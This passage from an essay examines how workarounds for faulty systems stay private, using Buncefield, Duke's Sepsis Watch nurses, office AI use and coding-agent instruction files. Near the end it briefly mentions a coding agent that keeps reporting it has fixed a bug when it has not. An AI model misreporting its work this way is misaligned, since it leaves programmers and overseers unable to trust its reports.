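Managers did hear about an earlier failure, in August 2003, when the gauge on another tank stuck during filling. The same two supervisors were on duty as on the night of the explosion. The fuel rose about four metres, to above the "high-high" alarm level, before the independent switch closed the inlet. A manager sent head office a report that named "inadequate procedure" as a factor, and the terminal manager told staff that they had risked a major accident. Total's own rules called for a full review after a near miss, but head office did nothing. Steel agreed with Chevron's lawyers that this had been a dress rehearsal for 2005. The supervisors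 may have concluded from it that the switch would stop the filling if a gauge stuck again.

Anyone who visited the control room could see smaller signs. The supervisors had brought in a small alarm clock, which they used to track where one product ended and the next began in the Finaline, and sometimes as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. One supervisor asked for a back-up to the independent switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. Shortly before the accident, the operations manager offered to resign because of the pressure of the job.

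In *Buncefield*, Macleod (2025) calls the alarm clock "a cry for help". She suggests that a manager who saw it might suspect the staff of napping and confiscate it, when it would be better to ask why they needed it. Her advice is sound, because the manager could have learned that staff wanted a warning that did not depend on the gauge. This is a little easier to see in hindsight, since the clock also had an everyday use. Macleod goes further than the regulator by suggesting that the supervisors set the clock because they doubted the independent switches as well as the gauges. She also seems to be mistaken in counting 14 "call-outs" to deal with the gauge, because supervisors cleared some of the 14 stickings themselves.

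Supervisors could set the clock correctly only if they knew how fast the tank was filling. They controlled the flow rate on the Finaline, but a distant control centre controlled it on the other two pipelines and sometimes changed it without telling them.

### Repair the fault, or record the compensation

The depot should have repaired or replaced the gauge on Tank 912 rather than written down how to cope with it. Stowing depended on someone noticing that the gauge had stuck, and a failure that nobody noticed could be catastrophic. If the depot had put the trick in a manual, every new supervisor would have known how to stow a gauge, but the tank would still have overflowed on 11 December because nobody saw that the reading had stopped.

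A different note might have prevented the accident by telling supervisors not to rely on any alarm on Tank 912, but to work out when the tank would be full and set the clock. Supervisors already had two ways to compensate for the gauge, stowing it and setting the clock. Stowing only restored the reading, while the clock could warn them even if the gauge stayed stuck. Anyone recording what operators do needs to ask which danger each habit guards against, because the most familiar habit may not be the most useful.

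The depot did try to have the gauge repaired, but it kept sticking after several visits from Motherwell. Under the American guidance, a site with a sticking gauge must stop receiving fuel until the gauge works or manual procedures are in place to do without it. A recorded workaround is therefore acceptable while a repair is pending, provided it does the job of the faulty instrument.

Stopping would have been expensive. The amount of fuel passing through the site had quadrupled since the late 1960s, storage was tight, and staff believed that slowing the two outside pipelines would bring a financial penalty. Because the supervisors fixed the problem privately, management didn't have to choose between that cost and the risk. With a written procedure, the choice would at least have reached someone with the authority to close a tank.

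It is less certain that written instructions would have changed what the supervisors did. Total argued in court that the man responsible knew his job perfectly well but was not paying attention that night. Steel rejected this, reasoning that without a written procedure a company has no standard for training or checking its staff, and that lax habits are most likely to develop in routine work. The record of fillings that had set off the alarms supported him. But staff did not properly use the defect log and safety manuals the depot already had, so they might not have properly used another document either.

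Repairs can also give operators something new to learn. When the old switch on Tank 912 stopped working, the depot replaced it with one that depended on the padlock. TAV had not told its customers that the padlock now mattered more. Like the incompatible updates in Bansal's experiments, the replacement failed in a way that its users had no reason to expect. The site's safety rules required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out.

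If one missed failure could be disastrous, even a difficult fault is therefore worth repairing, rather than just recording how operators compensate for it. Until the fault is repaired, operators should note each time they compensate, even if only with a tally mark on a sheet by the screen. If the gauge had stuck at an even rate, the sheet would have had four marks by the end of September, enough to justify replacing the gauge or closing the tank. Staff may be reluctant to keep a tally if it also reveals that they let a tank fill past its alarm. Aviation has tried to solve this problem with confidential reporting.

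Buncefield is an imperfect guide to AI systems. The gauge was a simple instrument with one recurring fault, which anyone could recognise by watching the reading while the tank filled. An AI model can give a fluent wrong answer that looks like its right ones, and operators may need months to learn where it does this. The accident also wasn't caused by anyone leaving, since both men on duty had been through the near miss of 2003. The case shows how knowledge can fail to reach an organisation while the people who have it still work there. It is also a single case, studied because it ended in disaster, so it can't be used to estimate how many other sites free their gauges in the same way without an accident.

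### What the regulators said in 2025

In December 2025, twenty years after the explosion, both halves of the regulator called Buncefield a turning point. In HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* (2025), the chief executive, Sarah Albon, said the investigations and new standards had left a legacy that still protects people. Ken Rivers, a board member who had led the joint task force of industry and regulators after the explosion, said that industry had become "more self-disciplined". The new standards included benchmarks for preventing overfilling and for automatic shutdown, so safety depends less on a supervisor noticing a reading.

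The Environment Agency said that for 13 years, no accident at a site under the COMAH rules had caused serious environmental damage beyond the site. That is encouraging, but such accidents are rare, and the 13 years begin about seven years after Buncefield. The claim also leaves out near misses. Tank 912 would have counted as a success by the same measure on the morning of 10 December 2005, even though its gauge had been sticking for more than three months.

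The Loss Prevention Bulletin asked its readers, "How do you prevent temporary fixes masking the danger signals?" Macleod suggests that managers go to the nearest control room and ask the people there what isn't working.

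## Hospital nurses and the Sepsis Watch alerts at Duke

Nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had to work with a warning system that was wrong far more often than the Buncefield gauge. The system, Sepsis Watch, estimates which emergency department patients are about to develop sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and is the leading cause of death in American hospitals. A team of Duke clinicians and data scientists built it, and they knew when they installed it that it would often be wrong. The hospital began using it in November 2018.

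Sepsis is hard to recognise early. No single test confirms it, and experts who review the same cases often disagree. In *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), a Duke clinician says the diagnosis often comes down to "gut instinct". Treatment is more standardised. A federal agency requires hospitals to report how often they complete a list of steps on time. Antibiotics, a blood culture and a lactate test are due within three hours. Before Sepsis Watch, Duke completed all three on time for only 51% of the patients who developed sepsis in its emergency department.

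### The alerts and the calls

Every hour, the model reads each adult patient's electronic record and estimates the chance that the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. According to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), a patient who scores above 60% gets a red card on a tablet, and one who already meets the criteria gets a black card. The score is easy to misread, because only 20% of the patients above that threshold were real cases. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of about 14 black cards and 7 red ones a day. At that rate, only one or two of the day's red cards would be right.

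The tablet went to one rapid response nurse on each 12-hour shift. Rapid response nurses watch for patients who are getting worse and give extra help anywhere in the hospital. The nurse had to call the emergency doctor in charge of each patient with a red or black card, but could not diagnose or treat sepsis herself. If the doctor thought the patient did not need treatment, the nurse moved the card to a page called "Screened". If the doctor agreed with the alert, the nurse moved it to "Treatment" and followed the patient until every step was complete.

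Duke chose this roundabout route because an earlier warning system had put pop-up messages straight into patients' records. That system produced more than 100 a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the messages.

The developers did not try to make the model's scores explainable. They argue that doctors already use laboratory tests without knowing how they work, and that the treatment for sepsis is much the same whatever the cause. This is reasonable as far as treatment goes, but without explanations, nurses had no answer when a doctor asked why the model had flagged a patient.

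Some of the model's inputs are actions a clinician may have taken because she already suspected sepsis, such as giving antibiotics or testing for lactate. Including these inputs improved the model's predictions. If doctors started waiting for an alert before ordering such tests, the model would lose some of the data it uses to predict sepsis.

### Repair work

The developers expected surprises and asked Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, to study the project. She and the sociologist Elizabeth Anne Watkins followed it for two years and published *Repairing Innovation* in 2020 through the research institute Data & Society. The fieldwork at Duke included more than 30 hours of observation and 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators. Elish had her own funding but also wrote papers with the developers, so she was not a complete outsider.

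Elish and Watkins describe much of what the nurses did as "repair work", which means mending the routines and relationships that a new technology disrupts. At Duke, the technology mainly disrupted rank, because nurses do not usually tell senior emergency doctors whom to examine. These nurses and doctors also often did not know each other. In Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (2023), one nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" Some doctors also saw no problem to solve, because they spent their days on broken bones and other emergencies and did not see the hospital's overall figures.

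The nurses developed their own ways of making the calls work. Before calling a doctor, they read through the patient's full record, a step the designers had not planned. The nurses with the tablet did not see the patients they were calling about, as Royer (2020) notes in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*. Nurses normally assess sepsis in person, but with practice these nurses became expert at doing it from the record alone. They also learned which times of day to avoid, sounded out the doctor's mood, and sometimes saved up several patients for one call.

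Dina Sarro, who helped lead the rapid response nurses, says in WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients* that the hardest part was when doctors demanded to know why the software had raised an alarm. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she says. Reading the patient's record beforehand gave her something to tell them.

Without an official explanation of the model, staff made up their own. One nurse believed that it searched the records for keywords, which it does not do. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Beliefs like these can lead staff to trust the model too much or too little. A nurse who thinks it searches for keywords might dismiss an alert because the notes never mention infection, although the model may be responding to the patient's blood pressure. The developers think staff trusted the model too much at first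 and corrected this with experience.

### Compensating for the model, and for the doctors

Some of this work compensated for the model's errors, and some for how hospital staff responded to its alerts. Reading the record did both, because it could show that an alert was doubtful and it prepared the nurse for questions. The nurses would have needed to choose a good moment to call even if every alert had been right.

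Elish and Watkins describe in detail how nurses handled a reluctant doctor, but say far less about which patients the model tended to misjudge. One reason may be that the nurses had little opportunity to use such knowledge. They had to call about every red card, so rejecting false alarms was officially the doctor's job.

The nurses were supposed to call about a high-risk patient immediately, but they worked around this by saving up patients for one call, which could be dangerous. Hao reports that they decided to make only one call a day. If alerts arrived evenly around the clock, the average alert would wait 12 hours, and doctors would hear about five in six patients only after the prediction's four-hour window had passed. The health news site STAT, quoted in HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, says that nurses bundled calls "at times", which seems more likely to have been the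 usual practice. Even a short delay, though, reduces the advance warning that doctors get from the model.

Hospital managers believed that Sepsis Watch had greatly improved care. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wonder whether any improvement came from the alerts or from the calls, which kept reminding doctors about sepsis. Duke's trial could not separate the two because it compared patients before and after a launch that introduced the alerts, the calls, new training and weekly performance reports all at once. To test the calls' effect, a hospital would have to try regular reminder calls without the model. A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, presents Duke's compliance figures as a sign of improvement, although they come from patients Duke treated before the launch.

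### What Duke wrote into its procedures

Some of what the nurses learned became procedure. They could send comments through a two-minute survey on the tablet or raise them at regular meetings, and a committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders decided what to change. At first, the nurse with the tablet gave reminders about overdue treatment to a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass them on. The committee then let the nurse with the tablet call the patient's nurse directly. Duke also started showing in each record which doctor to call. The nurses had begun to keep a standard paper form alongside the app. The version of the app released in January 2019 gave them more space for comments and a mark for treatments that a doctor had ordered. The developers also changed the training and documentation after hearing from Sarro and other nurses.

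These changes deal with whom to call and what to record. The skill of choosing when to call and reading a doctor's mood seems to have stayed with individual nurses. Some of it would be awkward to write down, since few hospitals want a list of short-tempered doctors. A rule that let nurses hold back calls would also have contradicted the instruction to call about every patient. Sarro now works for a different health system. She co-wrote the 2020 paper, so some of what she knew is in print, but her feel for particular doctors would be hard to pass on and of little use elsewhere.

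Duke made a better attempt to preserve knowledge about the model itself. In the three months before launch, the software ran without affecting care, and four clinicians who had helped design it used this time to become familiar with its output, which later helped them train others. Clinical leaders also reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay. The team then wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a medicine label. In it, they warn staff not to use the model in intensive care without further testing, and state that its accuracy is uncertain for patients who have sepsis more than once during a long stay.

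The sheet helps staff at a new hospital start to learn where the model makes errors, but they would still have to work out how to get a busy doctor to listen. Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two community hospitals in June 2019 and licensed the model to a company the following month. Sendak and colleagues estimate that the original project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees.

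### How good nurses hide faults

An anthropologist was watching when the nurses at Duke solved these problems, but usually nobody is. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) examines what nurses do when something goes wrong in ordinary work. It draws on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, and on interviews with 12 nurses. The researchers chose eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing is unlikely to explain the findings.

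The researchers recorded 194 failures. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, 86% were problems rather than errors, meaning that something the nurse needed, such as equipment, supplies or information, was missing, wrong or late. In "first-order problem solving", the nurse finds whatever is missing and carries on. Nurses did this quickly and well, especially the most experienced, but nurses rarely addressed the cause, according to the Harvard Gazette (2002). "There's no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures," Tucker told the Gazette.

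Suppose a ward keeps running out of a certain dressing, and each time a nurse spends five minutes fetching one from the ward next door. If this happens 20 times a week, the hospital loses 100 minutes, but no single nurse loses enough time to complain. The person who orders supplies could fix the problem by changing one number, but never hears about it because every patient got a dressing. The ward next door may now run short too, without anyone there knowing why. A less capable nurse might have left a patient waiting, and the complaint would have reached someone who could fix the cause. The supervisors at Buncefield hid the gauge's fault in the same way when they freed it without logging it.

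Nurses also have good practical reasons not to report problems. The Harvard Gazette says that their average task took two minutes, while documenting a problem could take seven. They already spent 42 minutes a day dealing with small problems, and generally stayed 45 minutes late without pay. At the rate that Tucker and Edmondson observed, a nurse meets between five and six problems in an eight-hour shift. Documenting them all at seven minutes each would take about 39 minutes, so telling nurses to report everything is unrealistic. A tally of recurring problems would take much less time.

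### A refusal in Nevada

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes how a nurse's superiors at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, nearly ignored his warning about a patient. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told the nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

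The story rests mainly on Hart's account, and the details vary. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) gives an earlier version in which the patient received a slow infusion of fluids instead. The incident happened "a few years" before the 2026 article. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the article's publication date only because nobody has published the incident's actual date.

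The alert may have been correct. The woman's low blood pressure was a reason to suspect sepsis, though neither account says whether she had it. The danger arose when the staff treated the alert as an order for fluids. The hospital could have first checked whether its protocol made an exception for dialysis patients and, if so, asked why the charge nurse did not apply it. It could then have searched its records for other dialysis patients with sepsis alerts, to see how much fluid they received and what happened to them. This search might have revealed earlier cases like the one Hart knew about.

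The Henderson hospital could probably have fixed the problem easily by requiring a doctor's decision before anyone gave fluids to a dialysis patient with an alert. At Duke, a doctor had to confirm that any patient needed treatment for sepsis, whereas in Henderson a doctor got involved only because one was within earshot. A spokesperson told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of the hospital's staff but would not discuss the case, so it is unclear whether the protocol changed.

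Hart explained the danger in a sentence or two, but other nurses in the same article describe knowledge that is harder to pass on. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, sometimes worries about a patient because of how the skin looks or feels. Her hospital tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that monitors vital signs, alongside its existing monitoring for about a year and then dropped it. Beebe says nurses were noticing the sickest patients much faster than the device did, and the hospital says the alerts offered no clear advantage. Because it ran both systems, the hospital could see what the device added without having to put Beebe's judgement into words.

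Some hospitals now treat handling alerts as a separate job. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that AI alerts often increase the risk of burnout if a hospital adds them without redesigning the work around them. WellSpan Health set up a team of remote nurses to assess sepsis alerts and recommend a response to bedside staff, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023). A team like this sees enough alerts to notice that the same kind of patient keeps causing false alarms, which a nurse who handles one alert a week cannot do.

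Staff can also put what they know into the system's settings. *Caring for intelligent machines* (Rubini and Miele, 2026) describes a dementia unit where an AI system monitors residents at night. Care workers kept adjusting the alarm settings to reduce false alarms and to suit how independent each resident was. A setting remains after the person who chose it leaves, but their successor may not know why they chose it.

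### When overriding an alert is a mistake

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that developers should believe the nurse when a doctor and a nurse disagree about an AI tool. That may be good advice for designing a tool, but staff who override a sepsis alert can also be wrong, and the patient may die as a result.

There is some evidence that acting on sepsis alerts saves lives. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) reports on COMPOSER, a system at two emergency departments in San Diego. Across more than 6,000 admissions, the death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points after it went live, or about 60 fewer deaths a year. The study compared patients before and after the launch rather than assigning them at random, so something else may have contributed. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*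 reports that researchers think responding quickly to alerts from TREWS, a Johns Hopkins University system, may help to save lives. This is also uncertain, because doctors may respond fastest to the patients who are most obviously ill.

These results suggest that ignoring alerts can be harmful, but they do not show how many overrides are justified. Even if that percentage were known, it could mislead. Duke's seven red cards a day make 210 in a 30-day month, of which about 42 are real cases. If a department rejected all 210 without looking, 168 of its overrides, or 80%, would be justified, but it would have dismissed 42 patients who were developing sepsis. If it examined each patient and rejected 150 cards, 5 of them wrongly, about 97% of its overrides would be justified and it would miss only 5 patients. A hospital therefore needs to count the real cases that its staff reject as well as the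 false alarms.

Accepting every alert risks overtreatment. Duke's trial included checks for this, because giving antibiotics very early may not help the patient. Hart examined the woman before rejecting the alert, and he gave a reason that a doctor could check on the spot. If a hospital recorded such reasons, it could later compare them with what happened to the patients and find out which ones to teach new staff.

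Duke already had most of what it needed to check rejected alerts, because the "Screened" page held only cards for alerts that a doctor had rejected. Someone could look up how many of those patients went on to develop sepsis. Accepted alerts are harder to judge. If a patient gets antibiotics early and never develops sepsis, the record doesn't show whether the treatment worked or the alarm was false. Sendak and colleagues warn that this will complicate retraining the model. A new version could learn from the nurses' successes that such patients were never at risk.

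## Language models in offices and software teams

The nurses at Duke had a committee that could turn their suggestions into procedure, but an office worker who finds a way round a language model's weakness may have nobody to tell, or good reasons to keep quiet. Shang Chieh Lee and colleagues describe such a case at an Australian university. Lee was working on a project to let staff without technical training put questions about a staff development fund to Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a language model. Copilot would search a log of the fund's transactions for the answers. But the log for a single faculty would probably exceed 35,000 rows a year, too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

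Lee got round this with a script that joined the raw data and summarised it in short report files, which Copilot could read. But a summary can only be used to answer the questions its author had in mind. If the script kept one total per department per month, a faculty with 20 departments would have 240 rows a year instead of 35,000. Copilot could identify which department spent most in March, but not whether somebody had claimed for the same conference twice. The script's author would know this, but a colleague typing questions might not.

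The script stayed outside the university's official systems largely because of office politics. On an earlier project, a manager with a reputation for knowing about IT had suggested connecting Lee's work to a centrally managed system. Lee declined, thinking this would burden the project with bureaucracy, and the manager later questioned Lee's job title in public. A senior leader then insisted that the staff development project cost nothing and go through central approval. Lee took the project to academics in other faculties and a research centre instead.

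The paper doesn't discuss what would happen if Lee left. The script would probably keep working until somebody renamed a column in the log or added a new type of payment. If it then stopped, Copilot could go on giving fluent answers from the last set of reports, even as the figures went out of date. The script could also become unnecessary. Lee doubted that a larger context window would solve the problem, because a 2024 study had found that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long input. Newer models may cope better, but only someone who knew why the script existed would think of testing them without it.

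This account of Lee's own workplace is based on Lee's field notes, memories and emails. An outside observer would probably have missed much of it. But the manager's side is missing, and he may have had a point, since a central system would have had someone to maintain it after Lee left. The four co-authors were Lee's supervisors, so they are not independent witnesses. The paper shows how a fix can end up privately held, but it doesn't measure how often this happens or how often Copilot answered correctly, with or without the script.

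### Why people keep a fix to themselves

One reason workers don't share what they learn about AI's weaknesses is uncertainty about the rules. Fortune (2024) reported that people hid their use of AI because their employers had not made clear what was allowed. Someone who isn't sure she may use a chatbot is unlikely to circulate a note on how to stop it from inventing figures.

Clear rules don't always lead people to share what they learn, however. OODA Loop's *Why Employees Aren’t Transparent About Their AI Usage* recounts a physician's story from a June 2026 Harvard Business Review article. His organisation had approved the AI tool DoximityGPT, and he had built a prompt template that he said "produces astoundingly good results". His colleagues had told him they were struggling with the same tool, and he thought the template would help them, but he had not shared it. The template is relational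 tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since he could have passed it on in an email.

According to another passage from the same article, quoted in Currier (2026), research on silence at work has mostly dealt with people who hide problems, whereas AI has added "the suppression of solutions". Operators usually do both at once. A physician who keeps his template to himself also conceals what the tool does badly without it.

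People may also lose standing by admitting that they use AI. The software company Atlassian found that workers who mentioned using it got lower ratings than those who did not. Workers who said AI had helped the team scored 11 percentage points higher on perceived effort than those who said it had saved time, but not mentioning AI still led to the best ratings. In companies that celebrate AI, the impression that its users were lazy almost disappeared, and they seemed more efficient than colleagues who did not mention it. An employer that wants workers to share their fixes can therefore reduce the penalty by celebrating AI use.

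Survey estimates of how common concealment is vary. Smith (2026) reports that 33% of people in a survey of 8,800 employees and business leaders used AI covertly, and that 42% felt they were cheating when they used it. According to EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily*, 45% of American employees have used AI at work without telling their supervisors. A survey of more than 48,000 people by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited with the physician's story, put the figure at 57%. Atlassian, however, says that nearly 80% of workers are entirely open with managers and colleagues about using AI.

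These results may conflict less than they seem to, because someone who once kept quiet about using AI can be open about it now. Several of the surveys also come from companies that sell software to employers. Even if employees were completely open about using AI, a manager would learn little about what they do to make its answers usable. EMARKETER reports that 24% of employees say whether AI helped them without detailing how or where.

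Secrecy is only part of the explanation. Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, reviews earlier research and concludes that most tacit knowledge goes unshared because nobody asks for it, people are busy, and they don't know who would benefit. A weekly ten-minute slot for AI tips might solve much of that, but it would not have led the physician to share his template, because he already knew who needed it.

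### Asking workers to teach an AI

Employers have begun to ask for this knowledge in a form that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) can use directly. This is usually a "skill", a folder containing a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts and reference material. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026) describes software that builds a skill from traces of a colleague's work. The skill records the colleague's rules of thumb and their limits, and keeps a history of corrections so that users can undo a bad one.

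Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested whether people would agree to have their expertise reused. They recruited 61 full-time professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing, and gave each an invented but realistic problem from their own field. The human resources staff, for example, had to handle an employee's complaint about a manager that the employee did not want on file. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model turned this into a draft skill, which they could correct. The researchers then asked one randomly chosen group for permission to let AI systems reuse the material, and the other group for permission to let human professionals reuse it.

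Thirty of the 31 people in the second group agreed (96.8%), but only 23 of the 30 in the AI group did (76.7%). The difference was statistically significant, though only eight people refused, seven of them in the AI group. Five people in the AI group mentioned fear of being replaced, compared with one in the other group. In both groups, a more common worry was that someone would apply the advice outside the situation it was meant for.

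People in the AI group also cared more about getting credit and being able to correct or withdraw what they had contributed. One wanted to be notified whenever anyone used their contribution, so they could correct outdated information. The employer would also benefit, because the person who wrote a tip may be the first to notice that it no longer works.

Participants in this experiment had little to lose, since they were giving away about an hour's work on an imaginary case. Someone with twenty years of private methods might be more reluctant. The knowledge was also about the job, not an AI's faults, and people might be more or less willing to share what they know about those faults.

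In another experiment, the economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li recruited 971 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Half watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from records of people's work, including their survey answers. The other half watched a similar video that left this out. The researchers then offered each person $10 for the right to use their past survey data. In the first group, 41% refused, compared with 25% in the second. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises the March 2026 version of the economists' paper.

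The size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft of *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) asked 1,039 American workers whether an AI project could use their answers to the current survey. Nearly everyone agreed, and the video reduced willingness by only about 3%. In the draft's questions about people's main jobs, the video made respondents more reluctant to document their work, demonstrate it on camera or accept more monitoring, and an index of all the withholding questions rose by 35%. But respondents were only predicting what they would do if their employer asked.

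The draft also reports that 60 per cent of the workers said they had information relevant to their work in the prompt history of a personal AI account. That history would contain much of a person's experience with a model's faults, in the form of reworded questions and corrected answers. The employer cannot see it, and the employee keeps it after leaving.

Cullen and colleagues argue that withholding knowledge is rational, because what a worker reveals can weaken her bargaining position later. In their model, the employer can use recorded knowledge to do without her, or to let a less skilled person do her job with an AI's help. Most participants wanted the right to sell their own data, but this could earn them very little. Suppose two support workers know the same way to calm angry customers, and an AI that has learned it from either of them is worth $100 to the company. If they bargain separately,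 neither can charge much, because the company can get the method from the other. Bargaining together would let them both refuse and claim a share of the $100. The economists therefore favour collective ownership.

It also follows from their model that someone gains little by hiding a trick that several colleagues know. The person who gains most from staying silent is the only one who knows where a system fails, and losing her knowledge would harm the organisation most.

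A trial running from July 2026 to July 2027 may show whether rewards can change this. Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers* describes the trial, at a large consulting firm where employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of them get credit for it through recognition, visibility and chances of promotion.

### What stays when the worker leaves

An organisation can keep using what employees taught an AI after they leave. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a support worker who rejects an AI assistant's reply to a customer and writes one that grants an approved exception for hardship. The system logs both replies. A quality team approves the worker's version as a reference answer that the assistant can look up in similar cases. The company may later use the pair of replies to train the assistant's successor.

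How useful a correction is to the next operator depends on how it is stored. If it is saved as a model answer, she can read it, and delete it if the hardship policy changes. Once the AI has been trained on it, the company still has the worker's judgement, but only as changes spread across the numbers that make up the AI model, which nobody can reliably find or remove. Ekelhart and colleagues recommend recording who supplied each item, for what purpose, and which later systems used it. They are mainly concerned with fairness to the worker, but the record would also help people check whether a correction still applies.

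The best evidence that an AI can spread one group's know-how to another is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. As Ekelhart and colleagues summarise the study, a company gave more than 5,000 customer support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of their most successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most. The successful workers did not have to write anything down, or even know what they were doing well.

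The assistant passed on knowledge of the work, but not of its own faults. Conversations with customers can show how a good worker finds out what is wrong and keeps someone calm, but those from before the assistant arrived cannot show where its suggestions go wrong. If the assistant sometimes proposed a refund that company policy forbids, the best workers' old conversations would contain no such refunds and no warnings about them. Operators would have to discover the fault by using the assistant, and the knowledge would spread only if the company collected the suggestions they rejected, as in the hardship example.

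The 15% is also a result for workers and assistant together, and includes whatever the workers did to catch bad suggestions.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers write down what they know about their AI tools more readily than the physician did. Many now work with coding agents, which use a language model to read, change and run software. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), teams give these agents a lasting memory in a text file stored with the project's code. Anthropic's Claude Code uses a file called CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex uses AGENTS.md. One such file, for a biology software library, has only 21 lines, which cover how to run commands, how to style code and where things are.

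The file becomes institutional knowledge as soon as someone saves it, because everyone on the project has a copy and the agent keeps using it after the author leaves. The author also benefits immediately because she no longer has to explain the same thing in every session. Writing the note is the quickest way for a programmer to fix the problem, whereas a Buncefield supervisor who logged a stuck gauge gained nothing for the time it took. She also has little wrongdoing to admit, at least where her employer approves of the tool.

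These files mostly contain information that a new human colleague would also want, rather than notes on the agent's faults. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025), a study of the files that people write for Claude Code, found that the most common content was how to build and run the software, followed by details of the code and its overall design. Half the files included an overview of the system.

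These categories don't show how many lines correct a known error. Someone may have added "Use this command to run the tests" because the agent kept using another one, or may have thought of it on the first day. A successor reading the file can see what to tell the agent, but not whether it would go wrong without the instruction.

The study left two further questions to future research: how the files change or decay over time, and whether they improve the agent's work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, offers some advice on the first. It recommends maintaining the files as carefully as a program's settings, and cites *Agent READMEs* as strong evidence. Its author keeps one file just to list the ways the agents have failed, but admits to some lapses. A tool for checking code reviews had a different number of rules than its own file stated at the top, and the introduction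 to a library of skills gave three different counts of its contents. A busy team probably has more trouble keeping its files accurate than someone who writes guides on the subject.

The evidence so far that the files help is weak. The same guide lists two tests from 2026, one by Gloaguen and colleagues and one by Khatri, as finding no benefit or conflicting results. The evidence for skills is similar. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a benchmark called SWE-Skills-Bench, in which skills brought limited gains on software projects and sometimes made the results worse because their advice conflicted with the project.

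This is evidence against writing down everything one can think of, but it is weaker evidence against notes on known faults. Suppose a file has 40 lines, and the agent could have worked out 35 of them by reading the code. The other five might each prevent a serious mistake that comes up once a month. Comparing the agent's average success with and without the whole file could easily miss their effect. To measure it, someone would have to remove those five lines one at a time and give the agent tasks on which it used to fail.

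Choosing those five lines takes judgement. *SkillLens* (2026) reports interviews with five people who write and update agent skills. Their main difficulty was deciding which errors deserved attention and then working out from particular cases what had gone wrong, rather than editing the text. Five interviews are very few, but the finding fits Stringham's experiment, in which people misapplied overly vague descriptions of a model's weaknesses.

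An instruction file also leaves out part of what an operator knows. It is written for the agent, so it has no obvious place for what the programmer must do herself. If an agent keeps reporting that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't, and telling it to be more careful doesn't help, she will learn to run the program and check. This habit may matter more than anything in the file, but it can stay private, like Lee's script.

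### An entry that a successor can test

When an instruction can prevent a fault, a team can write the entry so that others can later check whether it is still needed. Suppose an agent edits an old migration, one of the small files programmers use to change the structure of a database. Each copy of the database runs each migration only once, so the edit doesn't affect the live database, which has already run that file. The team builds the test database from scratch every time, so it includes the change, the tests pass, and nobody notices the mistake.

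| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Never edit an existing migration. Add a new one. |
| Reason | On 3 March 2026 the agent edited an old migration to add a column. All tests passed, but the live database never got the column. |
| Seen in | Version 2.1 of the agent's model |
| How to test | In a copy of the project without this entry, ask the agent to store customers' phone numbers. Do this 10 times, starting from a fresh copy each time. |
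| Remove when | The agent adds a new migration every time. |
| Last test | 1 September 2026, version 2.3: it edited an old migration in 4 runs out of 10. |

The instruction alone would be enough for the agent. The other rows are for the successor, who would otherwise have to guess whether she can safely delete the instruction. They also give her a check to run when the model changes, since an update can bring back an old fault.

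Ten runs may not be enough. If the agent still makes the mistake 40% of the time, the chance of ten clean runs is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the test will almost certainly catch it. But if the rate has fallen to 10%, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the successor could remove an entry she still needs. Thirty runs would reduce that chance to about 4%. How many runs are worth doing depends on how much damage the mistake can cause.

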